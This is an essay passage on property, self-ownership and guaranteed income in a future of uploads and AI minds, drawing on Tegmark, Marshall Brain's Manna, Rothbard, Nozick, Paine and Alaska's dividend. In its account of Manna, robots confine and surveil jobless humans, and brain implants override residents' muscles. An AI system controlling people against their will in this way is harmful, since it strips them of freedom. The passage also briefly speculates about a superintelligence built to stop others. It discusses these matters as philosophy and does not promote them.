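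A better libertarian answer would be to turn the Earth's capacity to lose heat into property. If the limit were 1% of absorbed sunlight, dividing it equally among 8 billion people would give each person 150 kilowatts. The average person uses about 2.5 kilowatts today, so each could rent nearly all of their allowance to machines. This would protect the climate and give every human an income. But someone would first have to choose the limit, measure everyone's heat and decide who got the allowances. When the United States created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, it gave most of them free to existing power stations according to how much fuel they had burned. If the world followed that precedent, most of the allowances would go to the machines already producing the heat.

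### Minds that own nothing

In a world where every piece of land has a private owner, a person who owns nothing can't lawfully stand anywhere without permission. The philosopher Herbert Spencer pointed this out in 1851, when he wrote that the landless could be evicted from the Earth. Jeremy Waldron argued in 1991 that because everything a person does has to be done somewhere, a homeless person barred from all private land is free to sleep or wash only where the rules for public land allow it. If all land is private, no such place exists. An upload without money is even worse off, because it can't think without using someone's computer.

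In *Manna*, a novel by Marshall Brain that Tegmark uses as a warning, robots have taken most Americans' jobs. The narrator lives in a housing project run by robots, which feed him. Nobody there has had any property stolen, but the robots won't let him leave, because without a job he would be homeless and the rich don't want to see homeless people. Tegmark adds that the authorities put birth control in the water so that the poor gradually die out and leave the rich with larger shares of the robots' output.

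Children, like new uploads, own nothing at first. Rothbard held that parents may not injure a child but that the law should not make them feed it. Other libertarians reply that whoever creates a helpless being owes it support, much as someone who knocks a stranger into a lake has to pull him out. The same principle would cover new uploads, and it fits the proposal that anyone who makes a copy should give it enough to live on. It doesn't help those whose parent or maker is bankrupt or dead, or adults who have lost everything.

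That leaves charity, which might take only a small share of a rich world's resources. If 10 billion humans each used 10 kilowatts, about as much as an American does now, they would need 10¹⁴ watts, less than a tenth of 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. A few generous machines could provide this. But they could stop at any time or attach conditions, as the robots in Brain's housing project do, and the people who depended on them would have no legal complaint.

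### Minds that somebody owns

Tegmark gives a more disturbing example of what his libertarian utopia would permit. A vindictive psychopath could legally torture an uploaded copy of his enemy in a virtual world. The copy could suffer pain more intense and longer-lasting than a biological body could. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, it would experience eleven months of torture in an eight-hour night.

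This is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's statement that property rights in this world extend to all intelligent entities, because the copy could apparently own a field but not itself.

Mistreating uploads might also be profitable. Econlib (2016) points out that the people who copy brains will at first decide which ones to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they could enslave the copies out of self-interest. According to the post, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves today is that employers don't know exactly how much a worker could achieve. With uploads, an employer could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see how much they got done, and hold every other copy to that standard.

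Many libertarians would say that Tegmark has left out the most important kind of property, self-ownership. Locke derives other property from each person's ownership of their own body and labour. If every mind owned itself from the moment it started running, torturing it would violate the one rule in Tegmark's world. This is a strong reply because it would outlaw the psychopath's conduct without adding a second principle.

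Self-ownership wouldn't help much if minds could sell themselves. Nozick thought a free society would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Rothbard disagreed because he thought nobody can hand over their own will. If Nozick's view became law, an employer could start a copy of an upload and, in its first minute, make it choose between signing a slavery contract and being switched off. To protect uploads, self-ownership would have to exclude the power to transfer, which is usually part of ownership.

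A mind that owns itself could still give up much of its freedom. *The Future of Slavery*, from Hanson's blog, divides slavery into packages of rights that owners can hold separately, and free people often sell some of these. Someone who takes a job lets an employer direct their work for a while, and the harder it is to change jobs, the more they resemble a slave. Someone who takes out a large loan may have to hand over part of their income for years. An upload that only one company was willing to run could legally own itself and still have no choice about its work.

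Makers could also design minds that wanted to serve. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that AI minds might live much like slaves and that their makers might select them for liking it. Tegmark considers whether an AI could be programmed to be happy in servitude, or might feel nothing. A willing servant has no complaint as a self-owner. Any objection would have to be to how its maker shaped it, before it existed and could own anything.

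Some minds might be able to suffer without being able to hold property or understand what it is. Dogs are like this, and the law forbids cruelty to them rather than treating them as owners of themselves. In 1822 Britain's Parliament made it a crime to abuse horses, cattle and sheep, and the ban applied to owners as well as strangers. A similar law could protect an AI before anyone decided whether it was a person. But that law would limit property rights rather than apply them. Inspectors would also have to search private computers for victims, and owners could refuse if property were the only rule.

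### A world without property

In Tegmark's egalitarian utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace because they have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income. He takes the idea from the second half of *Manna*, in which a company sells a billion shares at $1,000 each. It spends $250 billion of the proceeds on 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback, nearly an acre per share. Robots powered by the sun and wind make whatever the residents order and recycle it afterwards. Each resident gets 1,000 credits a week. A set of clothes costs 6 credits and most homes cost between 100 and 500 a week, so many people have credits left over.

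The company's principle that "Nothing is owned", one of nine, isn't entirely true. Residents have the use of their clothes until they die or choose to recycle them. The company also owns the land, which it bought, and the narrator gets in only because his father once bought him a share. Brain's residents have given up private fortunes, but they still rely on the outside world to respect the company's title to the land.

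This design protects residents from poverty and leaves them little reason to pollute for profit. It also takes away things that a rule of property might have protected. The company records everyone's movements so that nobody can commit a crime anonymously. Tegmark describes brain implants that let computers monitor residents' senses and temporarily take away control of their muscles if a resident seems about to break the law.

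Tegmark's main moral objection is that the robots are slaves. They do nearly all the work and appear fairly intelligent, yet people assume they have no consciousness and need no rights. A later chapter of Brain's story strengthens his case, because a character explains that the implant system "acts consciously" and doesn't blindly run a program, and that this is true of all the robots. The character may mean only that they think before they act, but residents who took the words literally would have to ask whether their endless vacation depended on forced labour.

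Tegmark also doubts that the egalitarian utopia would last. Humans there still invent the new technologies, and the novel doesn't explain why nobody has built a superintelligence. The implant network might become one. Some residents already live almost entirely in virtual worlds and might upload themselves, and then nothing obvious would stop them from increasing their own intelligence. He suggests that a single superintelligence, built to prevent any others, could keep humans in charge. But it would interfere with nothing else, so it wouldn't stop humans from causing great suffering.

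### Property with a guaranteed minimum

Many proposals keep private property but guarantee everyone something to live on. Moravec's tax on robot companies was one of these. In *The Second Intelligent Species*, Brain also recommends a basic income as a near-term solution to unemployment, so he doesn't think people have to abolish property before they can help the unemployed.

An older version comes from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797), which argued that the Earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the rest of humanity a rent. Paine proposed a fund that would pay each person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. A libertarian could justify this payment more easily than an ordinary tax, because it compensates the landless for something they have lost. If machines took over orbits and sunlight, a similar fund could pay every human a share of the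 rent, and owners in a world governed only by property rights might accept it as a condition of ownership.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The dividend would have been harder to cut if each resident had owned it, like a share in a company. But if residents could also sell their shares, some would soon have nothing again.

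| | Who receives a minimum | What pays for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property alone | Nobody | Nothing, apart from charity | Those without property depend on permission |
| Property with a basic income | Everyone the government counts | Taxes on owners | Lawmakers can cut it |
| Property with shares in natural resources | Everyone who holds a share | Rent from land, orbits and sunlight | Holders may sell, unless the law forbids it |
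| Brain's company | Every shareholder in residence | Its own land and robots | The robots have no share |

Each of the guarantees in the table needs a rule about copies. Suppose ten people divide a yearly rent of 1,000, and one of them makes 90 copies of herself. If every mind counts equally, each receives 10 instead of 100. If she and her copies have to split her original share, the other nine people still receive 100 each, but each of the 91 gets about 1.1, which may be too little to run on.

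It also matters whether the minimum depends on need. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. If a government always sent resources where they would do the most good, such beings might end up with nearly everything. If a human owned a fixed share of the sunlight, her claim to it wouldn't depend on how much she enjoyed it. For her, that is an advantage of property over a system based on need, provided she has a share to begin with.
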